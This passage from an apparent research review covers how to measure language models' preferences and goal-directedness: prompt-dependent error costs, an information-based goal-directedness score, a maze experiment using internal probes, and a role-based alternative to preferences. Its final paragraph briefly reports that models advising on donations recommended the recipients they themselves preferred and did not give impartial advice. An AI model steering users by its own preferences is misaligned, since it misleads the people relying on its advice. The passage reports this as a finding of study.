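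The fitted costs also depended on the prompt. Adding the true probability of illness should have changed only the models' beliefs, but the models deferred less, as if deferring had become more costly. Predictions that updated the beliefs but kept the old costs correlated weakly and negatively with the actual improvement (−0.26). With costs refitted to the new prompt, the correlation was 0.75. A developer could therefore report how a model trades off errors under a particular prompt, but would have to measure again after changing the prompt.

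Economists at the US Federal Reserve found similar instability in games about sharing money. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) report that most models favoured equal splits more strongly than people did in similar experiments, but that hiding the social context made the models' choices depend more on the payoff.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

Some measures ask how well a goal explains behaviour without requiring the behaviour to satisfy the axioms. The measure by MacDermott and colleagues still starts from a utility function, but it treats the function as a hypothesis that can be partly right. For every level of success an agent could achieve, it finds the most random behaviour that reaches that level. It then takes whichever of these predicts the agent's actions best and scores it as

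average log-probability of the agent's actions − log(1/n)

for a single choice among n options. For the mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is also 80%. Its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, which gives the score of 0.19. Inconsistent choices lower the score but don't make the test inapplicable.

The measure also gives a score of zero for any goal the agent cannot affect, which makes it a useful check on questionnaires. A model's answers about an asteroid strike don't change whether the strike happens, so by this standard they can't show that the model pursues the goal of preventing it, however consistent they are.

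Low scores are harder to interpret, because an agent may pursue a goal incompetently. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 measure by Everitt and colleagues that takes the agent's abilities into account. In the 2026 paper's experiment, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in a maze. It made more mistakes in larger and more complicated mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, as we would expect if it was pursuing the goal.

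The model also tended to pick up a key that opened nothing, doing so 67% of the time when given two equally short routes. Behaviour alone can't show whether the model valued the key or had mistaken it for something it needed. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained probes on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of its position and the goal's. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. If an agent heads for the wrong square, comparing its moves with such a map can show whether it has misjudged where the goal is or isn't trying to reach it.

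### Roles instead of preferences

Other researchers question the use of preferences altogether. Andrews cites Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues as questioning whether rational choice theory is a suitable foundation for describing language models. They argue that a ranking of outcomes leaves out much of what values mean to the people who hold them, that some values may have no common scale, and that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. They would hold an AI system to standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards.

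Some of the evidence fits the description of an assistant following its role. An assistant trying to write as its role requires would ignore the sponsor's prize but respond to being called a world-class essayist, as the seven models did. But many people would also expect an assistant to give impartial advice about donations, and the models in that study recommended the recipients they preferred. To test whether a role describes a model's conduct, a tester would have to write down what the role requires before looking at what the model does.
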